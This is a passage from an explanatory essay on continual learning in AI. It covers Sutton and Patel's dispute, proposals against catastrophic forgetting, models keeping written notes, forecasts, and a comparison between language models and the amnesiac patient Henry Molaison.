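Sutton also plays down teaching. He says that squirrels don't go to school and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Patel has the stronger argument, because much of human competence depends on teaching. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik take a middle position in a 2026 paper. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, they want to combine learning by observation with learning by action, with a controller directing the learning.

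Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In the conversation published by Sequoia Capital, he proposes giving every parameter its own learned step size, so that most parameters barely change with each new example. This would not help the café model, which can only learn the new price by changing the coffee number, but a large network has more parameters in which to store something new.

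His other proposal is continual backprop, which keeps adding new random units to the network. The experiments he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 dealt mainly with how networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. They don't show that the method stops a large language model from forgetting what it has learned. Javed thinks developers would have to train such a model from scratch with the new algorithms. He and Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these algorithms, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

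### Does a useful worker have to learn on the job?

In his 2025 essay, Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, and rated them five out of ten at simple language tasks. He could not train them as he would a new employee. He thought that if AI progress had stopped then, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

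He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. The teacher sends each student away after one failed attempt and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way. But a trained model is already past the beginner stage at most of the work people give it, so it is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a band for one night. Notes about keys and tempos would help her a great deal, though she would still play better after six months with the band.

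In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that broad training and long inputs may be enough. Amodei pointed to the success of programming tools. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code acts as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that a new programmer might need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read it into its prompt. He later estimated that a million tokens can correspond to days of human learning.

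*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that models keep a written record of their own work. After each task, a model would write short notes that stay in its prompt and longer documents that it can look up. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a model has room for 500,000 tokens of notes and adds 1,000 after each of ten tasks a day, so the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. According to the post, current models are not very good at writing or using such notes, but developers could train them by rewarding notes that help on later tasks.

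This could work well for facts, preferences and procedures. It seems less likely to work for judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words, such as a video editor's sense of when to cut. Frequent new versions help only if their training data includes that knowledge.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies instead that companies would reorganise work around what models can do rather than give up on them because they don't fit existing jobs. That is plausible, and it means a model could be very useful without matching human competence.

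Patel also argues in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers' spending on training models in particular skills is pointless if the models will soon learn on the job. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website replied that enough varied practice might itself teach models to learn new tasks faster, and suggested testing this.

In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In 2026 Amodei guessed that an AI video editor as good as a human with six months' experience was one to three years away. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but papers from that autumn still treat forgetting as a problem to manage.

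### The comparison with amnesia

Some people lose the ability to form lasting memories but keep most of their other abilities. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, who was 27 when a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Transformer describes the hippocampus as the part of the brain that stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex learns more gradually. After the surgery, Molaison scored above average on standard intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, but he forgot new people and events as soon as his attention moved elsewhere.

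| | Molaison after the operation | A language model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier knowledge | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Amount available at once | A few items | Up to a million tokens or more in some models |
| New facts | Very few lasted | None enter the parameters |
| New skills from practice | Some lasted | None enter the parameters |

Molaison's case shows that a mind can keep much general competence without forming many new memories, so a model's fixed parameters don't prove that it lacks intelligence. The case also supports Patel's point about work. Molaison later had a simple job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and after six months he could not describe the job or where he did it.

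The comparison with Molaison overstates models' abilities in one respect, because he could still improve with practice. In the early 1960s the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although each day he did not remember trying it before. A model with fixed parameters does not improve in this way unless its input includes something from the earlier attempts.

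In another respect, the comparison with Molaison makes models look less capable than they are. Molaison could keep a number in mind only by repeating it to himself, and a notebook would have taken him a long time to read. A model can process hundreds of pages of notes before it answers. Its developer can also change the model itself, whereas nobody could replace Molaison's hippocampus.
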